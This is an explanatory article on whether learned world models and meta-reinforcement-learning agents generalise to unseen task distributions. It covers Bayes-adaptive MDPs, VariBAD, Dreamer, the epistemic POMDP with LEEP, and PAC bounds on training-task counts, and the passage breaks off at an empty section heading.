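# Do learned world models generalise to unseen task distributions in meta-reinforcement learning?

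## Task families, hidden tasks and world models

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. An agent usually trains in a single environment, and a modest change to that environment, such as a heavier load or a new goal location, can make its learned behaviour fail. Meta-reinforcement learning (meta-RL) trains an agent on many related environments so that it can learn a new one from little experience. A world model learns to predict the next observation and reward from past observations and actions. An agent can train on these predictions, so it needs less real experience.

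The two techniques are connected because, when environments differ in their physics or rewards, a model can predict well in all of them only if it extracts from recent experience some information about which environment produced it. It is much less clear whether this still works when the new environments come from a different distribution than the training ones, and the answer depends a good deal on how the distributions differ.

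*A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the setting with a robot chef. The stove and pots are in different places in each home's kitchen. Training from scratch in each home would take too long and might damage the kitchen. A robot that has practised in many kitchens can arrive with a procedure for learning a new one, such as opening every cabinet when it first enters.

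### Tasks and families of tasks

Researchers usually describe an environment as a Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states $S$ and a set of actions $A$. The transition function $P(s' \mid s, a)$ gives the probability of moving to state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, and the reward function $R(s,a)$ gives the reward for taking that action. Each episode starts in a state drawn from an initial distribution $P_0$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 reduces the weight of later rewards. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ assigns probabilities to the actions in each state. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return, where the return $G = \sum_t \gamma^t r_t$ is the discounted sum of the rewards in an episode.

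A task is one such MDP. Tasks in a family usually share the same states and actions but differ in their dynamics, rewards or starting states. In one common test family, a simulated cheetah must run at a target speed that differs between tasks, so only the reward function changes. In another, a simulated walker has different physical parameters in each task, which changes the dynamics.

A contextual MDP describes the whole family of tasks with one extra variable, the context. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) defines it as a variable that acts as a seed, an identity number or a vector of parameters. The context determines everything about the task except the available actions and cannot change within an episode. In Procgen, a suite of video games with automatically generated levels, the context is the seed of a level. An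 agent may or may not observe the context. A self-driving car would know its destination but might have to infer the grip of the road. *Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites experiments by Benjamins and colleagues in which direct access to the context did not always help.

Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for a policy, and meta-RL looks for a learning procedure. Write $f_\theta$ for a procedure, with trainable parameters $\theta$, that turns the experience gathered so far into a policy. Training draws a task $w$ from a distribution $p(w)$, runs the procedure on it for a trial of one or more episodes, and then draws another task. In slightly simplified notation, the objective that Beck and colleagues give is

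$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{w \sim p(w)}\left[\,\mathbb{E}\left[\,\sum_{k \ge K} G(\tau_k) \;\Big|\; f_\theta, w\right]\right],$$

where $\tau_k$ is episode number $k$ of the trial, counting from zero, and the first $K$ episodes are free practice. With $K = 0$ every reward counts from the first step. With a larger $K$ the agent can afford early risks. An inner loop runs $f_\theta$ within a trial, and an outer loop adjusts $\theta$ across many trials. The expectation runs over $p(w)$ alone, so training puts no pressure on what the procedure does with tasks that $p(w)$ never produces.

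### The unknown task as a hidden state

At the start of a trial the agent does not know $w$. Humplik, Galashov and colleagues (2019), in *Meta Reinforcement Learning As Task Inference*, turn this ignorance into a standard kind of problem, the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which part of the state is hidden from the agent. The construction takes three steps:

1. Let the state be the pair $(s, w)$. Draw $w$ from $p(w)$ at the start and hold it fixed.
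2. Let $s$ change, and pay out rewards, according to task $w$.
3. Show the agent $s$ but never $w$.

The agent also needs the past rewards among its observations, because the reward function may be exactly what it has to find out.

In a POMDP the best action can depend on the entire history $\tau_{0:t}$ of states, actions and rewards. The belief condenses that history. It is the posterior probability of each possible task given everything observed so far, and by Bayes' rule it equals, up to a constant,

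$$p(w \mid \tau_{0:t}) \;\propto\; p(w)\, p_0(s_0 \mid w) \prod_{i=0}^{t-1} P(s_{i+1} \mid s_i, a_i, w)\, R(r_i \mid s_i, a_i, s_{i+1}, w).$$

Here $R$ is the probability of the observed reward. The first factor is the prior $p(w)$, and each later factor is the probability of one observed step if $w$ were the true task. The formula does not include the agent's action probabilities because the agent picks its actions without access to $w$, so those probabilities multiply the weight of every task by the same amount. Data from an old and worse policy therefore remains valid for training an estimator of the belief.

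Humplik and colleagues show that the current state and the belief together are all that an optimal agent needs. Two agents with quite different histories but the same state and belief can therefore act alike. Putting the belief $b$ into the state yields a Bayes-adaptive MDP, a formulation that *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) credits to Duff's work of 2002. Its states are the pairs $(s, b)$, known as hyperstates, and its rewards and transitions are averages over the belief:

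$$R^+(s, b, a) = \mathbb{E}_{w \sim b}\,[R_w(s,a)], \qquad P^+(s' \mid s, b, a) = \mathbb{E}_{w \sim b}\,[P_w(s' \mid s, a)].$$

Bayes' rule updates the belief after each step. With the belief included in the state, nothing relevant is hidden, so the Bellman equations, which express the value of a state in terms of the values of its successors, apply as in any MDP. Their solution is the Bayes-optimal policy, which has the highest expected return when tasks are drawn from the given prior. This policy explores only when it expects the information to add more reward in the remaining time than it gives up by exploring.

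Even a Bayes-optimal policy tends to earn less at first than a policy that knows the task in advance. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a racing car on an unfamiliar track. The Bayes-optimal driver accelerates and brakes a few times to find out how slippery the track is, and so loses time in the first episode.

### A worked example with three doors

Suppose a reward lies behind one of three doors, with prior probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The agent receives a penalty of 1 for each door it opens, and the search ends when it finds the reward. There are three tasks, one for each location, and the agent's initial belief is the prior.

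The agent opens door 1 and finds nothing. Bayes' rule sets the probability of door 1 to zero and divides the other two by their sum, 0.5, so the belief becomes (0, 0.6, 0.4). Door 2 is now the best choice. With probability 0.4 it is empty and the agent must also open door 3, so the expected number of further openings is 1 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.4. The expected total from the start is therefore 1 + 0.5 × 1.4 = 1.7 openings. Summing over the outcomes directly also gives 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.7.

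No other order does better, and the reverse order takes 2.3 attempts on average. An agent that already knew the task would always need exactly one. The best order averages 0.7 more because the agent doesn't know the task in advance, and no learning algorithm can avoid these extra attempts.

Posterior sampling, a popular shortcut, does worse here. The agent draws one task at random from its belief, acts as if that task were the true one, updates the belief and draws again. It therefore starts with door 2 or door 3 half the time, and needs about 1.90 openings on average. Regret is the expected return of the Bayes-optimal policy minus that of the policy in use, so posterior sampling has a regret of about 0.2. An agent that opens the doors in random order needs 2 openings on average and has a regret of 0.3.

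With three doors, there are only seven possible beliefs before the reward turns up, one for each set of doors already found empty, but with thirty doors there are more than a billion. Sorting the doors by probability solves this puzzle at any size, but most problems have no such shortcut. In general, the number of hyperstates grows exponentially with the planning horizon, as *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) notes, and solving large problems exactly is infeasible. Often the belief itself cannot be computed either, because its formula requires the true transition and reward probabilities of every task.

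Neural networks can approximate inference about the hidden task. Humplik and colleagues train one to predict the task from the history. This is ordinary supervised learning, with labels supplied by the designer of the training tasks and not needed at test time. VariBAD and Dreamer need no task labels because they learn from predicting what the agent observes.

### VariBAD: a belief over a learned vector

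*VariBAD* (Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues, 2019) replaces the belief over entire transition and reward functions with a belief over a short vector $m$, a latent task variable that stands in for the task's unknown parameters. All tasks share one learned transition function and one learned reward function, whose millions of weights hold what the tasks have in common. Both functions take $m$ as an extra input, and only the few numbers in $m$ differ from task to task.

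The encoder is a recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step. After each step $t$, it processes the latest state, action and reward and outputs the mean and spread of a normal distribution $q_\phi(m \mid \tau_{:t})$. A wide distribution means the agent is still uncertain about the task.

A decoder, used only during training, takes a value of $m$ from this distribution and reconstructs the whole trajectory, including the part after step $t$. For each step it receives the true state and action and must predict the next state and the reward. The state and action provide most of the information it needs, so $m$ has to provide whatever distinguishes this task from the others. Because the target includes the future, the encoder must infer things about places the agent has not yet visited. In the door problem, a well-trained encoder that has received only "door 1 is empty" would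 give an $m$ from which the decoder predicts a reward behind door 2 with probability 0.6.

The training objective for the encoder and decoder at step $t$ is

$$\mathrm{ELBO}_t = \mathbb{E}_{q_\phi(m \mid \tau_{:t})}\left[\log p_\theta(\tau_{:H^+} \mid m)\right] - \mathrm{KL}\left(q_\phi(m \mid \tau_{:t}) \,\|\, q_\phi(m \mid \tau_{:t-1})\right),$$

where $H^+$ is the length of the trial. The name stands for "evidence lower bound": the quantity never exceeds the log-probability that the model gives to the trajectory, so raising it pushes that probability up. The left-hand term measures the quality of the reconstruction. The KL term measures how far the distribution has moved since the previous step, and it penalises large moves, so the belief changes only when new evidence improves the predictions enough to pay for the change. At the start the comparison is with a standard normal distribution.

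The policy takes the current state and the mean and spread of $q_\phi$, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains it to maximise return. In practice, Zintgraf and colleagues do not backpropagate the policy's gradients into the encoder, which speeds up training and keeps the two objectives from interfering. At test time the decoder is unused and all weights stay fixed, so only the encoder's memory changes.

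The VariBAD paper compared its agent with the exact Bayes-optimal policy in a 5 × 5 grid. The goal is in a random cell away from the start. The agent receives a reward of 1 for each step on the goal and −0.1 for each step elsewhere, and it returns to the start after 15 steps. VariBAD searched the possible cells systematically. Its predicted chance of reward fell to zero in cells it had visited, and the spread of $m$ collapsed once it found the goal. From the third episode on, its return matched that of an agent that knew the goal's location. The Bayes-optimal policy reached this level in the second episode, and posterior sampling needed six episodes.

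On four simulated running and walking problems, VariBAD and a plain recurrent agent called RL² were the only methods in the comparison that adapted within a single episode. These results are good for fast adaptation, but they provide little evidence about performance on unfamiliar tasks. Two of the four problems contain only two tasks, running forwards and running backwards, so every test task in them is also a training task.

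### Dreamer: a world model with a memory

Dreamer comes from a different line of work, which aims at learning from images with fewer interactions and has no explicit notion of a task distribution. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, describe its third version. At its centre is a recurrent state-space model, which splits the model's state into a deterministic part $h_t$ and a stochastic part $z_t$:

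$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}), \qquad z_t \sim q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t), \qquad \hat z_t \sim p(\hat z_t \mid h_t).$$

At each step the model updates its memory $h_t$ with the previous action and the previous $z$, then predicts $\hat z_t$ from memory alone. When the new observation $x_t$ arrives, the encoder computes the actual $z_t$ from $h_t$ and $x_t$. Further networks use $h_t$ and $z_t$ to reconstruct the observation and to predict the reward and whether the episode continues.

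The deterministic part of the latent state carries information over many steps, and the stochastic part captures uncertainty about what comes next, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels* (2018), which introduced this design, reports that successful planning needed both parts.

The world model is trained with three losses. The first covers the reconstruction and the predicted rewards and continuations. The second trains the model to predict one step ahead by moving its prediction $\hat z_t$ towards the encoder's $z_t$. The third, weaker loss, with a weight of 0.1, moves $z_t$ towards $\hat z_t$ so that $z_t$ is easier to predict. The last two losses switch off below a small threshold, because otherwise the model could make its predictions trivially easy by encoding almost nothing.

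The policy then learns without interacting with the real environment. Starting from a state in stored experience, the model predicts 16 steps ahead, each from its previous prediction, while an actor network chooses the actions. A critic network estimates the return, including rewards beyond the sixteenth step, and the actor learns to favour actions that lead to higher estimates. In the real environment, the agent updates $h_t$ and $z_t$ from incoming observations and samples an action from the actor, without lookahead planning.

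$h_t$ can serve as an implicit belief about the task, because it depends on everything observed so far and, in a family of tasks, minimising the one-step loss favours keeping any information that improves the next prediction. After the agent finds door 1 empty, a well-trained model should predict a reward behind door 2 with probability 0.6, as VariBAD's decoder would, although Dreamer's state mixes this knowledge of the task with information about the agent's current situation. $h_t$ can retain only information that the model receives. The encoder takes in observations, and it receives past rewards only if a designer adds them to $x_t$.

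Hafner and colleagues report that their method, with one fixed configuration, outperforms specialised methods on more than 150 problems. They train the networks from scratch on each problem, so this result is not evidence of transfer between tasks.

Both systems therefore use the explicit predictions only in training, not when the agent acts. The encoder with its memory, and the policy that reads it, must generalise to a new task. The model could predict an unfamiliar task fairly well and the agent could still fail, because the policy was never trained on the region of latent space where the encoder places that task.

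### Three kinds of unseen task

An "unseen" test task may be a new draw from the training distribution. Humplik and colleagues, for example, train on 100 tasks and test on 1,000 held-out ones, and the standard Procgen protocol trains on 200 levels and tests on the full set of levels. Such a test reveals whether an agent has memorised its training tasks. The learned prior still matches the test distribution, so the agent's beliefs about a new task have a fair chance of being right.

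The test tasks may instead be interpolations, which lie inside the range of the training parameters but follow a different distribution. With one parameter, an agent might train with gravity at 0.5 and 1, then be tested at 0.75. Interpolation is more complicated with several parameters. In an example from Kirk and colleagues, training varies friction between 0.5 and 1 with gravity at 1, or gravity between 0.5 and 1 with friction at 1. A test with both at 0.5 combines values that each appeared in training, but never together. Kirk and colleagues call this combinatorial interpolation. The combination lies outside the support of the training distribution (the set of tasks with nonzero probability), so a task can be both an interpolation and out-of-distribution (OOD).

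Extrapolation tests use parameter values outside the training range, such as a friction of 1.1 with a gravity of 1.5. A test can also set one parameter outside its range and another inside. Kirk and colleagues consider interpolation easier than extrapolation for parameters with a natural order, and extrapolation to unseen values of an unordered category hardest. They see no reason to expect a standard policy to behave correctly on values absent from its training. Success requires something more, such as an assumption about how tasks vary or adaptation during the test.

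*Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (2025) gives an example of such an assumption. The method approximates the transition and reward functions as linear in the context around a training task and uses this approximation to generate training data for neighbouring tasks, so it can generalise only to tasks where the approximation holds.

A common measure for comparing the kinds of test is the generalisation gap, the average return on the training tasks minus the average return on the test tasks. A policy that acts at random has a gap near zero, so the gap means little without the test return. The gap can also reflect test tasks that are inherently easier or harder than the training tasks. Stronger gravity, for example, may lower the return of any policy, including the best one.

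### Zero-shot use and adaptation within an episode

The term "zero-shot" is misleading for recurrent agents, which can learn at test time. Kirk and colleagues rule out further training on the test tasks, but they allow a policy with memory to adapt during the single episode in which it is scored. VariBAD adapts in this way, changing its behaviour a great deal as evidence comes in while its weights stay fixed. Meta-RL trials often run over several episodes, with memory carried across them. These trials also count as zero-shot under a looser usage, which requires only that the network's weights stay fixed during the test.

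Other methods do change the weights. The best known, MAML, trains a network to be a good starting point for learning, then takes ordinary policy-gradient steps on each new task. Beck and colleagues return to the robot chef to compare the two approaches. A chef that adapts by gradient steps may touch a hot stove several times before it learns to stop, whereas a recurrent chef may need only one touch. But if no training kitchen had a stove, the recurrent chef is unlikely to learn to use one, while the gradient-based chef could still learn with enough data.

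Zintgraf and colleagues warned that VariBAD's inference would probably go wrong on out-of-distribution tasks, and that its policy would be unable to interpret the changed belief. They suggested monitoring the decoder, which VariBAD does not otherwise use at test time, because large prediction errors might indicate that the task is unlike those the agent has trained on and that it needs further training.

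## A guessing game: how limited training hides part of the test task

In the three-door problem, the agent is uncertain because it cannot see where the reward is. An agent that sees everything relevant can still be uncertain if it trained on too few tasks to know what its observations imply. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh et al., 2021) illustrates this with a robot zookeeper that has to find the otter habitat. An image specifies where the habitat is, so in the training zoos the robot can learn to classify the image and go straight there. In a new zoo the classifier may be wrong, and peeking into the habitats works better. But once the robot classifies the training images perfectly, it gains nothing from peeking during training, so it has no reason to learn to do it.

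### Guessing until right

The same paper turns this into an experiment with FashionMNIST, a dataset of pictures of clothing in ten categories. At the start of an episode the agent receives one picture, which stays the same throughout, and guesses its category. A correct guess ends the episode with a reward of 0. A wrong guess gives a reward of -1, and the agent must guess again. If the episode always ended after one guess, this would be ordinary image classification.

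Ghosh and colleagues trained DQN, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action in each state, on 10,000 pictures and tested it on new ones, allowing up to 20 guesses per picture. They gave the algorithm a record of every label tried on every training picture, so that poor exploration could not explain the result. The resulting policy is deterministic and has no memory. Because the picture looks the same after a wrong guess, the policy repeats that guess until it has used all 20.

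The experiment compared the DQN agent with two variants. One follows DQN for the first guess and then picks labels at random. The other uses a separately trained classifier and tries labels in order from most to least probable. All three performed equally well on the training pictures, but DQN did worst on the test pictures.

Later guesses can greatly change an agent's expected return, even when the accuracy of its first guess stays the same. Suppose the first guess is right for 90% of new pictures and the discount factor is 0.9. An agent that repeats a wrong guess forever loses 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 on each picture it gets wrong, so its expected return is 0.1 × (−10) = −1.0. If the agent switches to a second guess that is right, it loses only 1 on those pictures, and its expected return is −0.1. If it picks at random from all ten labels after the first error, its expected return is about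 −0.53.

Without discounting or a limit on guesses, the agent that repeats itself has an infinite expected loss, while one that guesses at random from the start makes nine errors on average. Rahme's thesis, *Learning Algorithms for Intelligent Agents and Mechanisms* (2022), includes the same work and makes this point with pictures of animals, where even a completely random guesser eventually names the animal.

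Rahme also derives the best policies for the game. With memory, the agent should try the labels in order of probability, as with the three doors. Without memory, it has to randomise, and with no discounting it should choose each label with probability proportional to the square root of its posterior probability. If two labels have probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, the agent without memory should guess them 75% and 25% of the time. It makes 0.6 errors on average, compared with 0.1 for the agent with memory. When only the first guess counts, as in supervised learning, always choosing the most probable label is optimal.

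### The epistemic POMDP

Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited knowledge, so more data could reduce it. Let $M$ be a complete environment, which fixes the dynamics and rewards for every context, including those absent from training. In the clothing game, $M$ assigns a label to every picture. The training data $D$ rule out assignments that contradict the training labels, but many others remain. Given a prior $P(M)$, Bayes' rule yields a posterior $P(M \mid D)$ over the remaining environments.

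The epistemic POMDP has the same form as the POMDP with a hidden task, but $M$ replaces $w$ and the posterior replaces the task distribution. Each episode begins by sampling one $M$ from $P(M \mid D)$, and this $M$ stays fixed and hidden. The missing information is different, because the agent sees the context (here, the picture) but does not know how the environment will respond to it.

Proposition 5.1 of the paper connects this construction to test performance. If the true environment comes from $P(M)$ and the algorithm receives evidence $D$ from it, then for every policy $\pi$

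$$J_{M^{po}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{M \sim P(M)}\left[J_M(\pi) \mid D\right].$$

The left-hand side is the expected return in the epistemic POMDP, and the right-hand side is the expected test return given the training data. Given $D$, the true environment has the distribution $P(M \mid D)$, so the expected test return is the average of $J_M(\pi)$ over that posterior. The epistemic POMDP samples its environments from the same posterior, so its expected return is the same average. An optimal policy for the epistemic POMDP therefore maximises the expected test return.

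The equation is an average over environments and assumes that the prior describes them correctly. It does not guarantee anything about a particular environment. If the prior assigns the true environment zero probability, so does the posterior, regardless of the amount of training data. A policy could then be optimal in the epistemic POMDP and fail in the real environment. The proposition therefore covers a shift between training and test tasks only if the prior already allowed for that shift.

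### Policies that ignore the uncertainty

If one policy is optimal in every environment consistent with the data, the agent can follow it without knowing which environment is real. Ghosh and colleagues use small constructed examples to show that slightly weaker conditions are not enough.

In one example, the agent can stay, for a reward of 0, or switch. Switching gives a reward of 1 per step in environment A, which has probability $1 - \varepsilon$, and $-c$ per step in environment B. Always switching is optimal with probability $1 - \varepsilon$. But with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $c = 200$, its average reward is $-1.01$ per step, compared with $-0.505$ for choosing between the two actions at random.

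Another example has two kinds of switch and two equally likely environments. Each switch earns 1 in one environment and loses 2 in the other, so either one loses 0.5 per step on average. The best policy without memory always stays. Staying is optimal in neither environment, so no mixture of the two environments' optimal policies could produce this policy. An agent that remembers its rewards could do far better by trying one switch, learning from the reward which environment it is in, and then earning 1 on every later step. With a discount factor of 0.9, its expected return would be −0.5 + 9 = 8.5.

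Adding randomness everywhere is not a reliable remedy either. In a binary tree, for example, the goal might be the leftmost or the rightmost end point with equal probability, while any other end point sends the agent back to the top. The best memoryless policy picks a side at random at the top and keeps going in that direction, reaching the goal on half its attempts. If it also has a 10% chance of turning the wrong way at every later branch, it succeeds on about 19% of attempts in a tree with 10 levels and about 0.3% in a tree with 50. A deterministic policy also fails, because it explores only one side. The agent should randomise only where it is uncertain, but the usual ways of adding randomness, such as rewarding a policy for unpredictable actions, do not depend on how uncertain the agent is.

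These are worst-case results, so they don't measure how much a typical agent loses. But they do rule out a general guarantee for policies trained as if the environment were known with certainty.

### LEEP: an ensemble of policies

Computing the posterior over environments is infeasible for games with image observations. Ghosh and colleagues approximate it with LEEP, short for Linked Ensembles for the Epistemic POMDP. The algorithm works as follows:

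1. Sample the training levels with replacement to make $n$ overlapping sets. Each set stands in for one environment from the posterior.
2. Train one policy on each set with PPO, a standard policy-gradient algorithm, and penalise each policy for differing from the combined policy.
3. To form the combined policy, take the highest probability that any member gives to each action, and rescale these numbers so that they sum to 1.

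LEEP acts more randomly where its members disagree. For example, if two members give two actions probabilities of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.8), the combined policy chooses them about 53% and 47% of the time. If both members give (0.9, 0.1), it also uses those probabilities.

The penalty comes from a lower bound on the return of a combined policy $\pi$ in a version of the epistemic POMDP with $n$ sampled environments. Let $\bar J$ be the average return of the $n$ policies, each in its own environment. Let $\bar\delta$ measure how far they differ from $\pi$: it is the average of $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi_i \,\|\, \pi)}$ over the policies and the states that each one visits. Then

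$$J(\pi) \ge \bar J - \frac{\sqrt{2}\, r_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\bar\delta,$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the largest absolute reward. The bound is high when each policy does well in its own environment and one policy can imitate them all. It is a very loose bound. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the subtracted term exceeds the largest possible return once $\bar\delta$ passes about 0.007. It motivates the algorithm but says little about how well LEEP will perform, so the evidence has to come from experiments.

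Those experiments followed the standard protocol on four Procgen games, with 200 training levels each and an ensemble of four policies. The four policies together had the same budget of environment steps as a single PPO agent. Rahme gives these test returns after 25 million steps:

| Game | LEEP | PPO | PPO with recurrent context encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 6.53 ± 0.12 | 5.11 ± 0.24 | 5.25 ± 0.5 |
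| Heist | 3.73 ± 0.45 | 2.84 ± 0.46 | 2.83 ± 1.04 |
| BigFish | 4.16 ± 0.42 | 3.89 ± 1.64 | 2.74 ± 1.1 |
| Dodgeball | 1.69 ± 0.18 | 1.68 ± 0.33 | 1.57 ± 0.3 |

LEEP is clearly ahead on Maze and Heist. The results on BigFish and Dodgeball are close to ties, although the paper also counts Dodgeball as a clear win based on longer training runs. With only 50 training levels on Maze, PPO's test return fell during training and ended below that of a random policy, while LEEP avoided this decline.

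Using an ensemble accounts for only part of the gain. Four policies trained without the penalty beat PPO on Maze but did not match LEEP, and averaging the members' probabilities also worked less well than taking the maximum. The Maze return rose with ensemble size, from 5.11 with one member to 5.85 with two, 6.53 with four and 6.91 with eight. Each member received the same amount of training in this comparison, so the larger ensembles used more in total.

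### Memory is not enough

The results most relevant to meta-RL are those for the recurrent context encoder, which reads the trajectory so far and predicts which training level the agent is in. The policy receives the encoder's internal vector as an extra input. The encoder identified the training level with more than 99% accuracy, yet the agent did no better than plain PPO on new levels. The agent could adapt within an episode, but it had learned to do so only among levels it could already tell apart.

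In *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL*, Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues (2023) hid the walls and the goal of the Procgen mazes, so an agent had to discover the layout by bumping into things. A recurrent policy trained on 128 mazes solved 85% of them but did about as well as a random policy on new mazes. In training, it could succeed by working out which known maze it was in, which doesn't help in a new maze.

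The same paper is the most direct later test of the epistemic POMDP. It accepts that an agent may need to explore at test time to resolve its uncertainty, but criticises LEEP for exploring with random actions, which are a poor way to search a maze. Its method, ExpGen, trains one policy to visit as many states as possible and an ensemble of other policies to earn reward. At test time the agent follows the ensemble when its members agree and the exploring policy when they do not.

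This works because exploration transfers to new levels much better than reward-seeking does. With 200 training mazes, the gap between training and test performance was 1.7% for the exploring policy and 38.8% for a policy trained on reward. ExpGen solved 83% of the test mazes, against 66% for the best earlier method. These results support the view that agents should act differently when uncertain, though ExpGen computes no posterior and is not guaranteed to be Bayes-optimal. The test levels came from the same generator as the training levels, so neither LEEP nor ExpGen was tested on a shifted task distribution here.

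### Planning in a single world model

LEEP is model-free, meaning that it learns policies directly from experience, without a world model, so applying the argument to an agent like Dreamer is an inference. When training tasks are few, many world models can fit them equally well and still disagree about a new task. An agent that fits one model and trains its policy on that model's predictions treats one of these candidates as the truth. In the constructed examples, doing this can lead to arbitrarily poor test returns.

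In the clothing game, a model that had memorised the training labels might predict with near certainty that a new picture shows a coat. A policy trained on such predictions would get no practice in recovering from a wrong first guess. Dreamer's memory only partly solves this problem. It can track the kinds of uncertainty present in training, such as which of three doors hides the reward, but it has no comparable way to represent uncertainty about the model's weights, because training produces only one set of them.

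Work on offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed dataset, uses the same idea. *Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive* (2022) defines an epistemic POMDP over the environments plausible given the dataset. In *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026) argue that policies should depend on the history even when the state is fully visible, because the data leave part of the environment undetermined. They treat a change in the environment after data collection as a separate source of uncertainty. They warn that a policy's memory may not be enough when the real environment differs substantially from the data, and suggest planning at test time, often with a learned world model.

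By the argument above, that planner would also need a measure of its model's uncertainty. One option is to train several world models on resampled sets of tasks and pick one at random for each imagined episode, without giving the policy the model's identity as input. A policy with memory could then learn to infer which model it is in. This would approximate the epistemic POMDP, but it would help on a shifted test distribution only if at least some models predicted the new tasks reasonably well.

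## The half-circle task: how many training tasks a guarantee needs

The guessing game and the mazes show that an agent with too few training tasks can learn the wrong behaviour, but they don't show how many tasks would have been enough. Two theoretical papers give upper limits on that number when training and test tasks come from the same distribution. One uses a method that restrains the policy, and the other uses a method that estimates the distribution of tasks.

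Many meta-RL experiments don't test how many training tasks are needed. The original VariBAD paper, for instance, drew fresh tasks at every training iteration, so its supply was effectively unlimited. The two theoretical papers sample $n$ training tasks once, independently, from an unknown distribution $f$, and then bound the regret on new tasks from $f$. Such results are called PAC, for "probably approximately correct", meaning that the regret is small with high probability over the sample of training tasks.

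### A goal somewhere on an arc

*Meta Reinforcement Learning with Finite Training Tasks* (Rimon, Tamar and Adler, 2022) illustrates the problem with an agent that moves in a plane. An action $a$ moves the agent from position $s$ to exactly $s + a$. The agent earns a reward inside a small disc centred on $(R\cos\theta, R\sin\theta)$, where the angle $\theta$ lies between 0 and $\pi$. The possible goals therefore form a half-circle, and $\theta$ alone determines the task.

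If all angles are equally likely, the Bayes-optimal agent searches along the arc until it finds the goal and then heads straight for it in later episodes. An agent that is optimal for five training goals would check only those five places. If the discs are small, it would miss most new goals.

Both papers use costs instead of rewards. Each step has a cost between 0 and $C_{\max}$ and a trial lasts $T$ steps, so the regret cannot exceed $C_{\max}T$, and any larger bound is uninformative.

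### Restraining the policy

*Regularization Guarantees Generalization in Bayesian Reinforcement Learning through Algorithmic Stability* (Tamar, Soudry and Zisselman, 2021) works with finite sets of states, actions and costs, so the half-circle must first be divided into a grid. A policy with memory picks an action for every possible history. With 10 × 10 cells, four moves and two cost levels, ten steps allow up to (100 × 4 × 2)¹⁰, or about 10²⁹, histories. The textbook bound for an agent that picks the best policy on its training tasks becomes informative only when the number of training tasks, $n$, exceeds roughly 10²⁹.

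That is far too pessimistic for most problems, but some do need exponentially many tasks. Tamar and colleagues construct a family of $2^T$ tasks, each with its own binary number of $T$ digits. The agent sees one digit per step, with a small chance of error, and then chooses between two actions. An arbitrary rule determines which action is right for each number. A random sample of $2^T$ training tasks (about a million when $T = 20$) misses about 37% of the numbers, and the agent has no evidence about the right action for those.

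The paper adds a penalty to the cost of each step to get a better bound for easier problems. The penalty is $\lambda$ times the $L_2$ norm of the action probabilities, which is largest for a deterministic choice and smallest when all actions are equally likely. This penalty makes the learned policy stable, meaning that leaving out one training task changes the policy only a little.

Suppose that moving a distance $x$ away from the best policy raises the penalised training cost by at least $\lambda x^2$. Leaving out one of $n$ tasks changes the cost difference between two policies a distance $x$ apart by at most $\beta x/n$, where $\beta$ measures how sensitive the cost is to the policy. If leaving out a task moves the best policy by $x$, then $\lambda x^2 \le \beta x/n$, so $x$ is at most $\beta/(\lambda n)$. Most of the paper's argument proves a version of the $\lambda x^2$ bound for decision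 processes, whose cost is not a convex function of the policy.

The resulting bound holds with probability at least $1 - \delta$:

$$\mathcal{R} \le 2\lambda T + \frac{\kappa}{\lambda}\left(4u + \frac{2}{n}\right) + 3u\,C_{\max}T, \qquad \kappa = 2|A|\,(D\,C_{\max}\,T)^2.$$

Here $|A|$ is the number of actions, and $u = \sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2n)}$ shrinks as the number of training tasks $n$ grows. A large $\lambda$ makes the policy stable but too random, which is where the $2\lambda T$ term comes from, while a small $\lambda$ increases the term with $\kappa$. With the best choice of $\lambda$, the bound shrinks as $n^{-1/4}$.

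The weak point is the constant $D$, which limits how much more likely any history can be in one task than in another under the same policy. The proof needs it because the penalty for changing the policy depends on how often each history occurs across the training tasks, while the effect of leaving out a task depends on how often the history occurs in that task. If only one training task can produce a certain history, leaving out that task removes all the evidence about how to act after that history, and the policy can change completely.

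$D$ is therefore finite only if every transition and every cost is possible in every task. The half-circle violates this condition because the same cell always gives a reward in one task and never in another.

Even when $D$ is finite, it can grow exponentially with the length of the history. Let $q$ be the largest ratio between the probabilities that two tasks give to the same single step. The ratio for a history of $T$ steps is the product of $T$ such ratios, so $D$ can reach $q^T$. With the best $\lambda$, the bound is proportional to $D$ and shrinks as $n^{-1/4}$, where $n$ is the number of training tasks, so $n$ must then grow as $q^{4T}$ to keep the bound constant. With $q = 2$, each extra step multiplies the number of tasks needed by 16, even before counting other factors.

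Tamar and colleagues suggest making $D$ finite by adding noise. With probability $\alpha$, a step leads to a random state and a random cost. On the 10 × 10 grid with two cost levels and $\alpha = 0.01$, this gives $q \approx 20{,}000$. Over ten steps, $q^T$ is about 10⁴³, so the bound is finite but too large to be useful.

The bound is much better in special cases. If the family has finitely many tasks, as with the three doors, the exponential dependence on $T$ disappears. The probability of the rarest task, $P_{\min}$, replaces $D$, and the regret falls roughly as $n^{-1/3}$. $D$ also stays smaller if tasks differ only in states that the agent can visit only a few times per episode.

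### Estimating the task distribution instead

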